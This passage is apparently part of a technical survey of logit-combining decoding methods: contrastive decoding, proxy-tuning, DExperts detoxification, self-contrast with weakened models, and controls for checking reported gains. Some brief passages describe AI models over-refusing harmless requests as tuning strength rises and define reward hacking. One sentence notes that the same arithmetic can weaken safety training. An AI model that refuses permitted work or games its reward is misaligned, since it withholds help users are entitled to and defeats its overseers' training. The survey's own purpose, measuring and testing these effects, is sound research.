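| Llama2-13B | 42.2 | 28.0 | 42.3 | 42.3 |

Varying β avoided most of the damage from strong contrast, but only Llama3-8B did clearly better than with ordinary decoding. The new method helped models answer questions that came with false documents, raising Llama3-8B's accuracy on them from 4.5% to 33.3%. But it lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score on Natural Questions, where the documents were reliable, from 60.4% to 48.4%.

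The more confident model can be wrong. In the example where the expert favours the wrong answer more strongly than the amateur does, the expert's highest probability is 0.50 and the amateur's is 0.40, so the method would apply contrast and strengthen the wrong answer. If labelled questions show that the amateur is more reliable on a type of task, turning contrast off for that type is safer than relying on confidence.

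## Steering a large model with the difference between two small ones

A developer may want a large model to follow instructions or reason at length but be unable to fine-tune it, because training costs too much or the owner keeps the model's weights private. If the large model's logits are available, the developer can tune a small model instead and add the resulting change to the large model's logits:

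new score = large untuned logit + m × (small tuned logit − small untuned logit)

The multiple m sets the strength and is usually 1. Written with probabilities, the formula is

p(v) ∝ L(v) × S⁺(v)^m × S⁻(v)^(−m)

where L is the large untuned model, S⁺ the small tuned model and S⁻ the small untuned model. This is a product of experts in which one model has a negative weight. The exponents sum to one, so the formula avoids the double counting of a plain product. At m = 1 it has the same form as the earlier rule for combining two documents, with the small untuned model in place of the shared starting distribution.

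When m = 1, the sum can also be written as the small tuned model's logit plus the difference between the logits of the large and small untuned models, so the method adds a contrast between two general models to a small specialized model.

### What the method assumes about tuning

At m = 1, the method would reproduce a tuned large model exactly if tuning shifted the large model's logits by the same amounts as the small model's, apart from a constant added to every logit. Otherwise, the error in each logit is the difference between the two shifts.

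Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, give a theoretical reason to expect similar shifts. They treat tuning as a search for answers with a high reward r, with a penalty of strength b on the KL divergence from the untuned model. The best solution is

tuned(y) ∝ untuned(y) × exp(r(y) / b)

for each complete answer y. The log of the ratio between the tuned and untuned probabilities is therefore r(y) / b plus a constant, whatever the size of the model. If both models learned the same reward with the same penalty, their shifts would match.

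This doesn't show that they do learn the same reward. Any tuned model fits the equation for some choice of r, including a model that learned something false. The result also concerns complete answers, while the method works token by token. *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias* (2025) offers a fallback for cases where the shifts don't match, which is to block the k tokens that the second small model lowers most relative to the first and leave the large model's other logits alone.

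### One shift that carries over and one that does not

Mitchell and colleagues illustrate a successful transfer by asking where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. Tuning teaches the small model to answer with a place, and the large model supplies the correct one. The table uses invented probabilities for two versions of this example.

| | Paris (correct) | Wrong city | 1955 (year of birth) |
|---|---|---|---|
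| Large untuned model | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.64 |
| Small untuned model | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| Small tuned model, version A | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.05 |
| Combined, m = 1 | 0.78 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| Small tuned model, version B | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Combined, m = 1 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| Combined, m = 2 | 0.03 | 0.96 | 0.01 |

In version A, tuning makes both cities about 2.4 times as probable and the year much less probable. The small model's odds favor the wrong city by three to two both before and after tuning, so they cancel in the difference. The combination therefore keeps the large model's five-to-one odds for Paris and answers correctly, even though the small tuned model alone would not.

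In version B, tuning also raises the probability the small model gives to its top answer. Its odds in favour of the wrong city rise from 1.5 to 18, a factor of 12, which is enough to make that city more likely than Paris when the change is applied to the large model. Tuning the large model directly in the same way would probably have raised its probability for Paris. A small model's factual mistake therefore carries over to the extent that tuning strengthened it.

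### From less toxic text to instruction following

In *DExperts*, Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) used this arithmetic to make GPT-2 Large less toxic. They tuned one small model on non-toxic comments and the other on toxic ones, then subtracted the toxic model's logits from the non-toxic model's. They considered only tokens in the large model's nucleus, to exclude implausible ones. For each of 10,000 harmless prompts, they sampled 25 short continuations. The share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation fell from 52.0% to 12.8% at m = 2, while perplexity under a larger model rose from 25 to 32. Human readers still found the text as fluent as before.

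The positive model improved the results. When Liu and colleagues replaced it with the base model, which makes the method ordinary contrastive decoding with β = 2, the toxic share was 19.1% and perplexity reached 52. The difference was larger when they tried to continue negative prompts in a positive tone. The full method succeeded in 36% of continuations, compared with 4% when it only subtracted a negative model, so moving away from one kind of text doesn't necessarily lead to the desired kind.

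Mitchell and colleagues applied the idea to chat models in a method called emulated fine-tuning. They steered the largest models in the Llama, Llama-2 and Falcon families with pairs of 7B models and tested the combinations on everyday requests and factual questions. The combinations achieved nearly 70% of the improvement in factual accuracy between the small and the large tuned models, but a smaller share of the improvement in helpfulness. GPT-4 graded the answers and agreed with human fact-checkers on only 61% of a sample, although the paper's review of 30 disagreements mostly favored GPT-4.

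In *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) called the method proxy-tuning. With a 7B pair, they reported that it closed an average of 88% of the gap on standard benchmarks between the untuned Llama-2 70B and its official chat version, and 91% for the 13B model. These averages overstate the method's contribution because the untuned model barely follows instructions, and the small tuned model alone already closes much of the gap. The last column below therefore measures progress from the small tuned model to the large tuned one.

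| Task | 70B untuned | 7B tuned | Combined | 70B tuned | Gap closed from 70B untuned | Gap closed from 7B tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions | 3.7 | 82.5 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 97% | 70% |
| GSM8K, chat models | 9.6 | 23.0 | 32.0 | 51.8 | 53% | 31% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 42.3 | 55.9 | 59.2 | 68.3 | 65% | 27% |
| GSM8K, tuned for the task | 9.6 | 40.6 | 53.9 | 67.9 | 76% | 49% |
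| TriviaQA, tuned for the task | 45.2 | 55.8 | 62.7 | 63.1 | 98% | 95% |
| Writing Python functions | 62.0 | 68.9 | 70.7 | 89.2 | 32% | 9% |
| Data-science code | 43.9 | 53.6 | 50.6 | 67.6 | 28% | Below the 7B model |

The method did best on trivia, where the large model had the facts and the small one had learned the answer format. It did worst on code, where tuning had taught the small model much that the large general model lacked. On mathematics, it also lost much of the benefit of tuning the large model itself. In written answers to TruthfulQA, however, the combined 70B model was truthful 92.3% of the time, compared with 85.8% for the official chat model, and was only slightly less informative.

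Tuning seems to transfer best when it changes how a model answers more than what it knows. An analysis of individual tokens fits this pattern. In solutions to maths problems, proxy-tuning raised the probability of the chosen token by an average of 0.13 on the left side of equations, where the model sets up a calculation, and by 0.06 on the right, where it states the result.

### Transferring long reasoning

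Two papers tested whether steering a large model with a small one that checks and revises its work would make the large model do the same. *RAST* (Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used small Qwen2.5 models trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning. *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) used a 1.5B model trained on long solutions from DeepSeek-R1. Both steered a 32B model at m = 1.

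| Test | Small pair | 32B untuned | Small tuned alone | Combined | 32B tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, Ouyang and colleagues | 7B | 68.6 | 76.3 | 79.0 | 81.3 |
| MATH-500, Ouyang and colleagues | 14B | 68.6 | 78.2 | 80.7 | 81.3 |
| AIME 2024, Ouyang and colleagues | 14B | 3.3 | 14.4 | 18.3 | 27.6 |
| Average of six benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues | 1.5B | 35.0 | 33.1 | 42.5 | 60.2 |

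The combination beat both of its parts in every row, but it remained well behind direct tuning on AIME, a hard mathematics competition, and with the 1.5B pair. On MATH-500, Ouyang and colleagues' 1.5B pair closed only 40% of the gap, compared with 82% for the 7B pair and 95% for the 14B pair. Part of this difference may come from the prompt, which did not match the one used to train the 1.5B model.

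Ouyang and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning changes a model's choice of a few tokens, those that start a check or a new approach, and does so in much the same way at every model size. When they fed each tuned model's solutions to its untuned version, the untuned model's top choice matched the next token more than 95% of the time. This shows that tuning changes few choices at each size, but not that the changes are the same across sizes. The transfer results are better evidence for that.

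Zhang and colleagues also raised the AIME 2024 score from 22.5% to 35.8% by replacing the 1.5B pair with a 7B pair. They do not report the 7B reasoning model's own score in this comparison, so the large model may have added little to that score or even lowered it.

The reported failures show that a small model can pass on bad habits as well as good ones. In a geometry problem, the combined model lacked the necessary insight and repeated the same derivation for over 1,000 tokens before guessing. In a problem about a game, it correctly found that 21 was a winning position, then listed it as a losing one and abandoned the right pattern. In a third problem, it kept rereading the question instead of questioning its own assumption.

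Training the small model on the large model's mistakes may help. Zhang and colleagues trained it to prefer correct answers from either model to wrong answers from the other. The average rose by only one point, to 43.5%, and accuracy on code fell because the training covered only mathematics. *Advanced Black-Box Tuning of Large Language Models with Limited API Calls* (2025) also uses the large model's logits while training the small model, and recommends the same steering strength during training and use.

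The three models must normally share a vocabulary, but *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) removes this requirement by combining predictions for bytes instead of tokens. With this method, a pair of 1B OLMo2 models improved Llama-3.1-8B, and the combination also beat the tuned 1B model.

### Detoxification in 2026

*Detoxification for LLM* (April 2026) reports less favourable results for DExperts on larger models. The toxicity column shows the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations was toxic. Each cell gives the result without DExperts, then with it.

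| Model | Toxicity | Perplexity | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 54% / 48% | 17.5 / 18.1 | 31.8 / 30.8 |
| Llama-2 7B | 59% / 45% | 7.5 / 10.6 | 40.9 / 37.8 |
| OPT-6.7B | 79% / 60% | 16.7 / 26.7 | 34.1 / 35.6 |
| Falcon-7B | 59% / 29% | 10.7 / 28.2 | 39.3 / 36.8 |

The paper's method uses two models instead of three and applies them to training data. A general model rewrites toxic text while a small toxic model's logits lower the scores of the tokens that the toxic model favours most. Models fine-tuned on the rewritten text were toxic on 13% to 18% of prompts. Untreated GPT2-XL was toxic on 54%, although the abstract gives 42%, which is the score of two competing methods. The same toxicity classifier helped to select the rewritten texts and measured the results, which probably favours the method. With a 7B general model and a 0.5B toxic model, the contrast had almost no effect.

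### What happens above a multiple of one

If the large model and the small untuned model are the same, the three-model formula reduces to a mixture of one model's tuned and untuned versions. When m is above 1, this mixture is contrastive decoding with β = m − 1 and the untuned version as the amateur. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) proves that using a multiple of m is equivalent to training with a penalty of b/m instead of b, because raising exp(r / b) to the power m gives exp(r / (b/m)). For example, m = 2 gives the model that training with half the penalty would have produced.

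The penalty is meant to prevent reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward by exploiting flaws in how training scores its answers. If the reward slightly favours long or evasive answers, a higher multiple favours them more. In one example, a chat model asked how to make a fake credit card declined at both m = 1 and m = 10, but at m = 10 its words ran together. With three models, a high multiple also exaggerates any mismatch between the small model's shift and the one the large model needs.

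In the proxy-tuning experiments, a drawback appeared at much lower strengths. As Liu and colleagues raised m from 0.2 to 2, the share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA kept rising, but the share of informative answers peaked at 0.4. They suggest that stronger tuning made the model decline to answer more often. Lowering the strength has drawbacks too. In version B of the Yo-Yo Ma example, m = 0.5 ranks Paris above the wrong city again, but ranks the year above both.

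A multiple of 1 is a reasonable start, and it worked best in Zhang and colleagues' tests. But the same multiple can produce a small change with one tuned model and a large change with another. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) therefore recommends measuring the change by KL divergence from the starting model. The same arithmetic can also weaken a model's safety training.

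### Testing for inherited flaws

A developer can inspect the difference between the two small models before applying it to the large one. *Diff Mining* (2026) runs a tuned and an untuned model over many texts and lists the tokens that most often have the largest logit differences. If the tuning was meant to teach reasoning but names, stock phrases or refusals dominate the list, the difference contains something unwanted.

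The next step is to compare the large untuned model, the small tuned model and the combination at several strengths, such as 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 1.5, on three kinds of held-out test:

- **Facts.** Select questions that the large model answers correctly, with a few worked examples in its prompt if necessary, and the small tuned model gets wrong. Count how often the combination repeats the small model's wrong answer. If this count rises with m, the small model's errors are carrying over.
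- **Fluency.** Measure perplexity under a separate model, repeated phrases and the share of answers that reach the length limit. Have people read a sample too, since readers of the *DExperts* output did not notice the fluency loss that perplexity suggested.
- **Over-refusal.** Ask harmless questions that sound risky, such as how to kill a frozen computer process, and count refusals and evasive answers. Score truth and usefulness separately, because a model can avoid false statements by not answering.

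If the small tuned model alone does as well as the combination, as it did on some of the coding tests, running the large model too uses more compute without improving the results.

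## Contrasting a model with a weakened copy of itself, and checking that the gain is real

Contrastive decoding normally needs a second, weaker model with the same vocabulary, and for many models no suitable one exists. A developer can instead run one model twice, once normally and once with something removed or damaged, and use the weakened run as the amateur. The two runs share a vocabulary, but the weakened one may not be a useful amateur.

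### Ways to weaken a model

A language model is a stack of layers, and an output head turns the last layer's result into logits. *DoLa* (2023) applies the same head to an earlier layer and uses those logits as the amateur's. At each token, it picks the candidate layer whose distribution differs most from the final layer's, measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence. The idea is that factual knowledge enters mainly in the later layers, so subtracting an earlier layer's logits should emphasize that knowledge.

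One difficulty is that the head was made for the last layer. Gera, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Bad Advice*, trained a new head for the middle layer of a 24-layer GPT-2 model. With greedy decoding on Wikipedia prompts, contrast raised the diversity score (lower for repetitive text) from 0.21 to 0.75. Ordinary sampling from the 50 most probable tokens already scored 0.96. Adding contrast to sampling did not improve diversity, but it raised coherence slightly, from 0.57 to 0.61.

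*PruneCD* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that *DoLa*'s amateur had an almost uniform output distribution in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its average entropy on 1,000 trivia questions was 11.75, compared with 1.37 for the full model and 11.76 for a uniform distribution over the model's roughly 128,000 tokens. Subtracting a uniform amateur only changes the temperature, so it can't change a greedy answer.

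The proposed amateur skips a few layers and runs all the others, including the last. In a preliminary test on the same trivia questions, it skipped the eight layers after *DoLa*'s exit point. It had an entropy of 2.27 and shared on average 15.5 of its top 25 tokens with the full model, while *DoLa*'s amateur shared 0.4. The final method removes one layer at a time, measures accuracy on multiple-choice TruthfulQA questions, and skips the layers whose removal lowers accuracy the most. This takes 32 tests for a 32-layer model, whereas trying every set of four layers would take 35,960.

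| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Greedy | *DoLa* | *PruneCD* |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, truthful answers | 88.9 | 79.1 | 92.8 |
| TruthfulQA, informative answers | 42.0 | 66.5 | 85.2 |
| TriviaQA | 67.0 | 67.3 | 67.5 |
| Natural Questions | 37.0 | 37.3 | 37.6 |
| StrategyQA | 75.4 | 73.4 | 76.6 |
| GSM8K | 77.2 | 78.2 | 81.4 |

The model gave informative answers twice as often, mostly because it was more willing to answer, and this result comes from the benchmark that also guided the choice of layers. Factual recall improved by about half a point. The four-point gain on GSM8K is more interesting because the layers were not chosen for mathematics. Yu and colleagues also penalized repeated words, so a fair comparison would apply the same penalty to greedy decoding.

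Other methods damage the input or the model's access to it:

| What the amateur lacks | How | Error it should enlarge |
|---|---|---|
| A document | Leave it out of the prompt | Answering from memory |
| Access to the prompt's details | Switch off the attention heads that retrieve them | Answering from memory |
| A clear image (visual contrast) | Add random noise to the picture | Naming objects that usually appear in such scenes |
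| A sensible instruction (instruction contrast) | Put a misleading role description before the question | Naming objects that are not there |
| The useful parts of an image (self-introspective contrast) | After the early layers, keep only the parts that received least attention | Naming objects that are not there |
| Sound | Remove the recording or add noise to it | Ignoring the recording |

The second row is a method named DeCoRe, which the survey *Beyond Tokens* (2026) describes.

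### The damage has to enlarge the error

Contrast helps the right token against a wrong one only if the damage lowers the right token's logit by more than the wrong one's.

Suppose that a picture shows a fork and no knife, and the model gives "fork" a probability of 0.40 and "knife" 0.45. If the model favors "knife" because knives are common on tables, noise in the picture can strengthen that bias and change the probabilities to 0.20 and 0.50. Contrast with β = 1 then makes "fork" about twice as probable as "knife". Now suppose that the model starts with the same probabilities but favors "knife" because it mistook a shiny handle for one. Noise hides the handle, and the probabilities become 0.30 for "fork" and 0.25 for "knife". Contrast then makes "knife" about 1.5 times as probable as "fork".

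So damaging an input enlarges errors that come from ignoring it and shrinks errors that come from misreading it. Subtracting the damaged-input logits makes the misreading errors worse. This is the earlier condition on logit errors, ρk > 1, applied to a single model.

### A controlled test in image generators

The cleanest test of this requirement comes from diffusion models, which generate a picture by removing noise in many small steps. In *Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself*, Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2024) describe a method they call autoguidance. At each step, it extrapolates from a bad model's prediction past a good model's prediction, using a weight w that corresponds to 1 + β.

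They damaged a well-trained generator mildly to make the expert and more heavily to make the amateur. One kind of damage was dropout, which switches off random parts of the network, and the other was extra noise in the input. They measured quality by FID, the distance between the statistics of generated and real pictures, where lower is better. The undamaged generator scored 2.56.

| Damage to expert | Damage to amateur | Expert's FID | Amateur's FID | Best FID with guidance |
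|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% dropout | 10% dropout | 4.98 | 15.00 | 2.55 |
| 10% more noise | 20% more noise | 3.96 | 9.73 | 2.56 |
| Dropout | Noise | 4.98 | 9.73 | 4.98 |
| Noise | Dropout | 3.96 | 15.00 | 3.96 |

Subtraction completely undid the harm when the damage was matched, but it didn't help at any strength when the damage was mismatched. Both halves of the table use the same amateurs, so their low quality can't explain the difference.

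Real generators aren't degraded by artificial dropout, though. When Karras and colleagues made an amateur by artificially damaging an ordinary generator, it "did not work at all". Reducing the numerical precision of a compressed model even further did not help either. A smaller model with a sixteenth of the training did work, improving FID from 2.56 to 1.34. Shorter training alone gave 1.51, and a smaller size alone gave 2.13. Every trained model is somewhat too small and undertrained, so an amateur with more of these weaknesses exaggerates faults the expert already has. O'Brien and Lewis found that early checkpoints also made good amateurs for language models.

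*In-situ Autoguidance* (2025) nevertheless proposes making the amateur by switching on dropout in the main model, which avoids training a second one. It states the same requirement, that the amateur's errors should point in the same direction as the main model's and be larger. The earlier negative result is a good reason to test this for each model.

### What contrast repairs in audio models

*How Contrastive Decoding Enhances Large Audio Language Models* tested the requirement by examining instead which errors disappear. It compared four kinds of amateur on three models that answer questions about recordings, with greedy decoding as the baseline. The two best amateurs were the model with the recording removed and the model with noise added to the recording. Prompting the model to ignore the audio and using the *DoLa* method both did worse than greedy decoding in several tests.

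Each cell lists accuracy with greedy decoding, then with contrastive decoding when the amateur gets no recording, then with contrastive decoding when the amateur gets a noisy recording. SAKURA mainly tests perception, such as recognizing a speaker's emotion, and the other two benchmarks require more reasoning.

| Model | SAKURA | MMAU | MMAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 69.6 / 82.7 / 77.6 | 67.8 / 71.6 / 70.4 | 45.1 / 54.3 / 53.1 |
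| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 75.0 / 76.1 / 78.1 | 62.1 / 59.2 / 64.1 | 48.1 / 46.2 / 49.0 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 74.2 / 76.8 / 76.3 | 75.0 / 73.9 / 72.8 | 60.8 / 61.0 / 60.0 |

Only Qwen2.5-Omni gained much, and the types of error each model made explain why. GPT-4o sorted the wrong answers into four types, and it agreed with human annotators about as often as they agreed with each other. In Qwen2.5-Omni, contrast corrected 41% of the answers that falsely claimed there was no audio and 34% of the guesses and refusals, but only 23% of the answers with flawed reasoning and 19% of the confident assertions. About two thirds of Qwen's errors were of the first two types. Those types were rare in the other models. Flawed reasoning accounted for 80% of DeSTA's errors, and nearly all of Audio Flamingo's were confident assertions.

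Luck may inflate even the lower correction rates, because replacing a wrong answer on a four-option question with a random other option gives the right answer a third of the time. Contrast also made 6% to 9% of the right answers wrong. A model that keeps 94% of its right answers and corrects 18% of its wrong ones becomes more accurate only if its accuracy was below 75% to begin with.

Much of the effect comes from changing the first word of the answer. Without the recording, the amateur tends to begin with "Hmm" or "Sorry", and subtraction suppresses these openings. Among answers that originally denied hearing any audio, 56% of those whose first word changed became correct, compared with 10.5% of those whose first word stayed the same. Among answers with flawed reasoning, the figures were 24% and 23%, so changing the first word made almost no difference.

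This improves on greedy decoding, but a simpler remedy might achieve the same gain without a second run, such as a fixed penalty on "Sorry" and "Hmm" or a sentence telling the model that a recording is attached. The study did not include such a control. It recommends sorting a sample of a model's errors before running the model twice per token, which is sensible for any scheme of this kind.

### The claim for noisy images

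Models that describe pictures often mention objects that aren't in the picture, an error called object hallucination. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding* (2023) proposed subtracting the logits that the model produces for a noisy version of the picture from those it produces for the original. Its main evidence came from POPE, a benchmark of questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?". Half of the questions ask about objects that are in the picture. The other half ask about absent objects, which are chosen at random, because they are common, or, in the adversarial version, because they often appear alongside the objects in the picture.

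Accuracy on one adversarial set rose for all three models. But a hallucination in this test is a false "yes", and readers can use the published precision and recall to calculate the rate of false "yes" answers.

| Model | Accuracy, sampling | Accuracy, visual contrast | False "yes" rate, sampling | False "yes" rate, visual contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 75.1 | 76.1 | 29% | 37% |
| Qwen-VL | 75.5 | 80.0 | 20% | 24% |
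| InstructBLIP | 70.6 | 75.1 | 43% | 36% |

Two of the three models hallucinated more often with visual contrast. Their accuracy rose because they also answered "yes" more often when the object was there.

### A lean towards "yes" and a disguised greedy search

Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, traced the gains to two causes that have nothing to do with seeing better. Their first tests used greedy decoding with LLaVA-1.5-7B on two collections of photographs, COCO and GQA:

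| | COCO, random: accuracy | Share of "yes" | GQA, adversarial: accuracy | Share of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 87.1 | 39.2 | 80.9 | 54.0 |
| Visual contrast | 88.6 | 46.4 | 78.0 | 63.3 |
| Self-introspective contrast | 87.9 | 42.3 | 79.9 | 57.8 |

With a noisy picture, the model mostly answers "no". Subtracting the output from that run pushes the answer towards "yes" whatever the picture shows. This helps on the first set, where the model answered "yes" too rarely, and hurts on the second, where it already answered "yes" too often.

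To confirm this, Yin and colleagues built two sham methods. One added "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt, and the other changed the answer to "yes" whenever the two probabilities were close. On the first set, the shams scored 87.6% and 89.6%, so the second beat visual contrast.

The other cause is the plausibility threshold, which drops tokens far less probable than the expert's top choice. In one example, the model gave "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%, so sampling would answer wrongly about one time in eleven. A threshold of α = 0.1 sets the cutoff at a tenth of the top probability, or 9.1%, which removes "yes" and turns sampling into greedy decoding for this question. Many papers compared contrast plus the threshold with sampling that had no threshold.

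Across three models and three versions of the GQA questions, visual contrast beat plain sampling by an average of 2.0 points, and the threshold alone beat it by 1.4. The subtraction therefore added about 0.6 points, some of which could come from the lean towards "yes". On the adversarial questions, switching to greedy decoding helped LLaVA-1.5-7B more than adding visual contrast did. The model scored 75.1% with sampling, 76.4% with sampling and visual contrast, and 80.9% with greedy decoding alone.

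Visual contrast also made greedy decoding worse outside POPE. The share of captions that mentioned an absent object rose from 21.6% to 25.4%. Some later work has kept the same baseline. *Mitigating Hallucination in Multimodal LLMs with Layer Contrastive Decoding* (2025) still samples its answers and uses a threshold of 0.1. *Energy-Guided Decoding for Object Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) is more careful, since it compares with greedy decoding and reports the imbalance between "yes" and "no" answers alongside accuracy.

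### Whether the adjustment depends on the error

Contrast that leans towards "yes" could still be informative if it pushed less hard when the object was absent. Bendre and colleagues tested this on 9,000 POPE questions with LLaVA-1.5-7B. They ranked all the questions that the model answered "yes" by how strongly contrast pushed towards "no". Their AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen false "yes" ranks above a randomly chosen correct one. A value of 0.5 means the push is unrelated to the error.

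| | AUC | Average push, false "yes" | Average push, correct "yes" | Accuracy | Accuracy with the average push on every question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual contrast | 0.523 | +3.32 | +3.60 | 85.0 | 86.5 |
| Instruction contrast | 0.639 | −0.17 | −0.06 | 85.0 | 84.9 |
| Self-introspective contrast | 0.691 | +1.61 | +3.11 | 85.9 | 86.4 |

The pushes are in log odds, and positive values favour "yes". Visual contrast pushed 96.5% of the false answers further in the wrong direction. Instruction contrast pushed in the right direction on average, but far too weakly to matter against the typical answer's lead of about 3.

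The last column replaces each method's adjustments with their average, which does not depend on the picture. Accuracy rose for two methods and barely changed for the third. The best constant scored 86.9%, compared with 85.5% for greedy decoding. Bendre and colleagues chose this constant using the same questions they tested it on, but a single number fitted to 9,000 answers is unlikely to overfit much.

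They also checked that their test could detect a useful adjustment. An artificial one, built from the model's internal signals about whether the object was present, reached an AUC of about 0.89. The contrastive adjustments failed partly because the amateur runs still contained most of the same information about the object, and subtraction cancels whatever the two runs share. The overlap was especially large with instruction contrast, which leaves the picture intact.

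The result is decisive for visual contrast but less so for self-introspective contrast, where the AUC of 0.691 is well above chance. The paper calls the relationship too weak to be useful, partly because it explains under 3% of the variation in the adjustments. But only 7% of the "yes" answers were false, so even a moderate difference between true and false answers would explain little of that variation. The method does contain some information about the error, but its general push towards "yes" outweighs it.

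In captions, the threshold accounted for most of the improvement. The table gives the share of 500 captions that mentioned an absent object:

| | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| Sampling, visual contrast and threshold | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| Sampling, self-introspective contrast and threshold | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Sampling and threshold only | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
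| Greedy | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

Greedy decoding did best throughout. Bendre and colleagues then replaced the contrast in LLaVA with random noise of the same average and spread, and kept the threshold. Noise scored 51.4% when it replaced visual contrast and 51.5% when it replaced self-introspective contrast. Differences of two points mean little with 500 captions, so noise did as well as self-introspective contrast and better than visual contrast.

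Another of the paper's arguments is weaker because it relies on a biased sample. Contrast had raised the scores of most hallucinated words that appeared in the captions, but raising a word's score makes it more likely to appear. Examining the ten leading candidates at each step avoids this problem. Among those candidates, self-introspective contrast on LLaVA lowered the scores of 61% of the hallucinated objects and raised the scores of 59% of the real ones. The other eight combinations of model and method showed no clear pattern of this kind.

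### Evidence on the other side

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONCOR*, accept much of the criticism but argue that it should not extend to every method. They asked 2,000 multiple-choice questions with five objects as options, which removes the lean towards "yes", and they left out the threshold. For each question they checked whether contrast moved the real objects up relative to the absent ones. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on questions with one correct option:

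| | Moved the right way | Accuracy, β = 1 | Accuracy, β = 3 | Answers corrected / spoiled at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contrast | – | 71.1 | 71.1 | – |
| Visual contrast | 41.6% | 69.2 | 63.3 | 62 / 100 |
| Instruction contrast | 93.6% | 77.5 | 83.2 | 135 / 8 |
| Self-introspective contrast | 74.7% | 81.5 | 77.2 | 288 / 81 |
| AvisC | 98.3% | 83.1 | 87.2 | 255 / 15 |

AvisC, which neither critique tested, builds its amateur from the parts of the image that the model's attention selects. AvisC and self-introspective contrast both improved accuracy on all four models in the study, but instruction contrast lowered it from 21.8% to 12.8% on the larger InstructBLIP model.

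Visual contrast, the original method, fails here too, so the two sides agree about it. The evidence for the other methods is promising but incomplete. If the amateur's distribution were uniform, the measure in the first column would equal the expert's own preference for the real object over the average absent one, and it would be positive on most questions even though the amateur contributed nothing. Contrasting with such an amateur sharpens the expert's distribution, which raises accuracy when answers are sampled, and the paper's term "sampling accuracy" suggests they were. More contrast would then raise accuracy further, as it did for two methods. A comparison with greedy decoding would show how much of the gain is real.

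Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?*, report that contrast weakly predicts which words in a caption are hallucinated. They removed the picture from the amateur's input and used the difference in log probability as the predictor, which had an AUC of 0.588 on 50 pictures. They consider this better than entropy, which scored 0.380. But a score below 0.5 means the prediction points the wrong way, and reversing it gives entropy a score of 0.620 without a second run of the model. In the same study, visual contrast was 3.5 to 6.4 points less accurate on POPE than beam search without contrast.

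The critiques examine a model contrasted with itself on a damaged input, usually at β = 1, and don't test a separate amateur model. The detailed analysis by Bendre and colleagues covers a single 7B model on yes/no questions. O'Brien and Lewis found gains on GSM8K when they compared greedy decoding with and without contrast. GSM8K's questions are open-ended, so contrast can't raise scores there by favouring "yes". The gains in *PruneCD* and the audio study also hold against greedy decoding. However, none of these studies compared contrast with a constant shift or matched noise, so their gains are only partly tested.

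### A test protocol

The controls below apply to any combining or contrasting scheme. Each one removes the part of the scheme that is supposed to produce the gain but keeps an incidental effect.

| Control | How to run it | False gain it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | Choose it on separate questions and run it alone | The scheme beats its average or weaker members, but the best one would have done as well |
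| Greedy decoding | Take the expert's top token every time | The scheme only makes the output less random |
| Threshold alone | Keep α and the sampling settings, and set β to 0 | Removing improbable tokens helps, and the subtraction adds nothing |
| Constant shift | Add one fixed number to the logit of each answer option, the same for every question | The scheme corrects a general lean towards one answer |
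| Matched noise | Replace the scheme's adjustments with random ones of the same average and spread | Any disturbance of that size would do as well |
| Equal compute | Spend the same running time on more samples from the best model, and take a vote | The gain comes from extra computation |

The first four checks take little work. A developer can run the constant shift on stored logits, and for yes/no and multiple-choice tests this is often enough to settle whether the gain is real. In free text, the equivalent is a fixed change to the logits of the tokens that the scheme affects most, such as the opening "Sorry" in the audio models or the token that ends an answer.

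Shuffling is a stricter version of the matched-noise test. The developer takes the adjustments that the scheme computed for one question and applies them to another question with the same answer options. This preserves the exact distribution of the adjustments and breaks only their link to the original question. If accuracy stays the same, the second model or damaged run contributed no information about individual questions.

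If contrast doubles the running time, a fair comparison at equal compute is a vote over ten contrasted answers against a vote over twenty plain ones. Comparing one contrasted answer with two plain ones wouldn't work, because a majority vote can't settle a disagreement between two answers. The plain vote is hard to beat on reasoning problems, where voting over 20 samples raised LLaMA-65B's GSM8K accuracy by 17 points without any contrast.

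Voting schemes have no logits to shift or perturb, so the important comparisons are with the best single model's greedy answer and with repeated samples from that model. The whole list applies to methods that pool probabilities, with the second model's logits in place of the contrast adjustments.

The controls should be tuned as carefully as the scheme, with the constant, the temperature and β all fitted on one set of questions and the results compared on another. Detecting small differences also requires a large test. Self-introspective contrast beat greedy decoding by 0.42 points on POPE and changed at least 3% of the answers. By the earlier formula, reliably detecting a gain that small would take more than 13,000 questions, and the test had 9,000.

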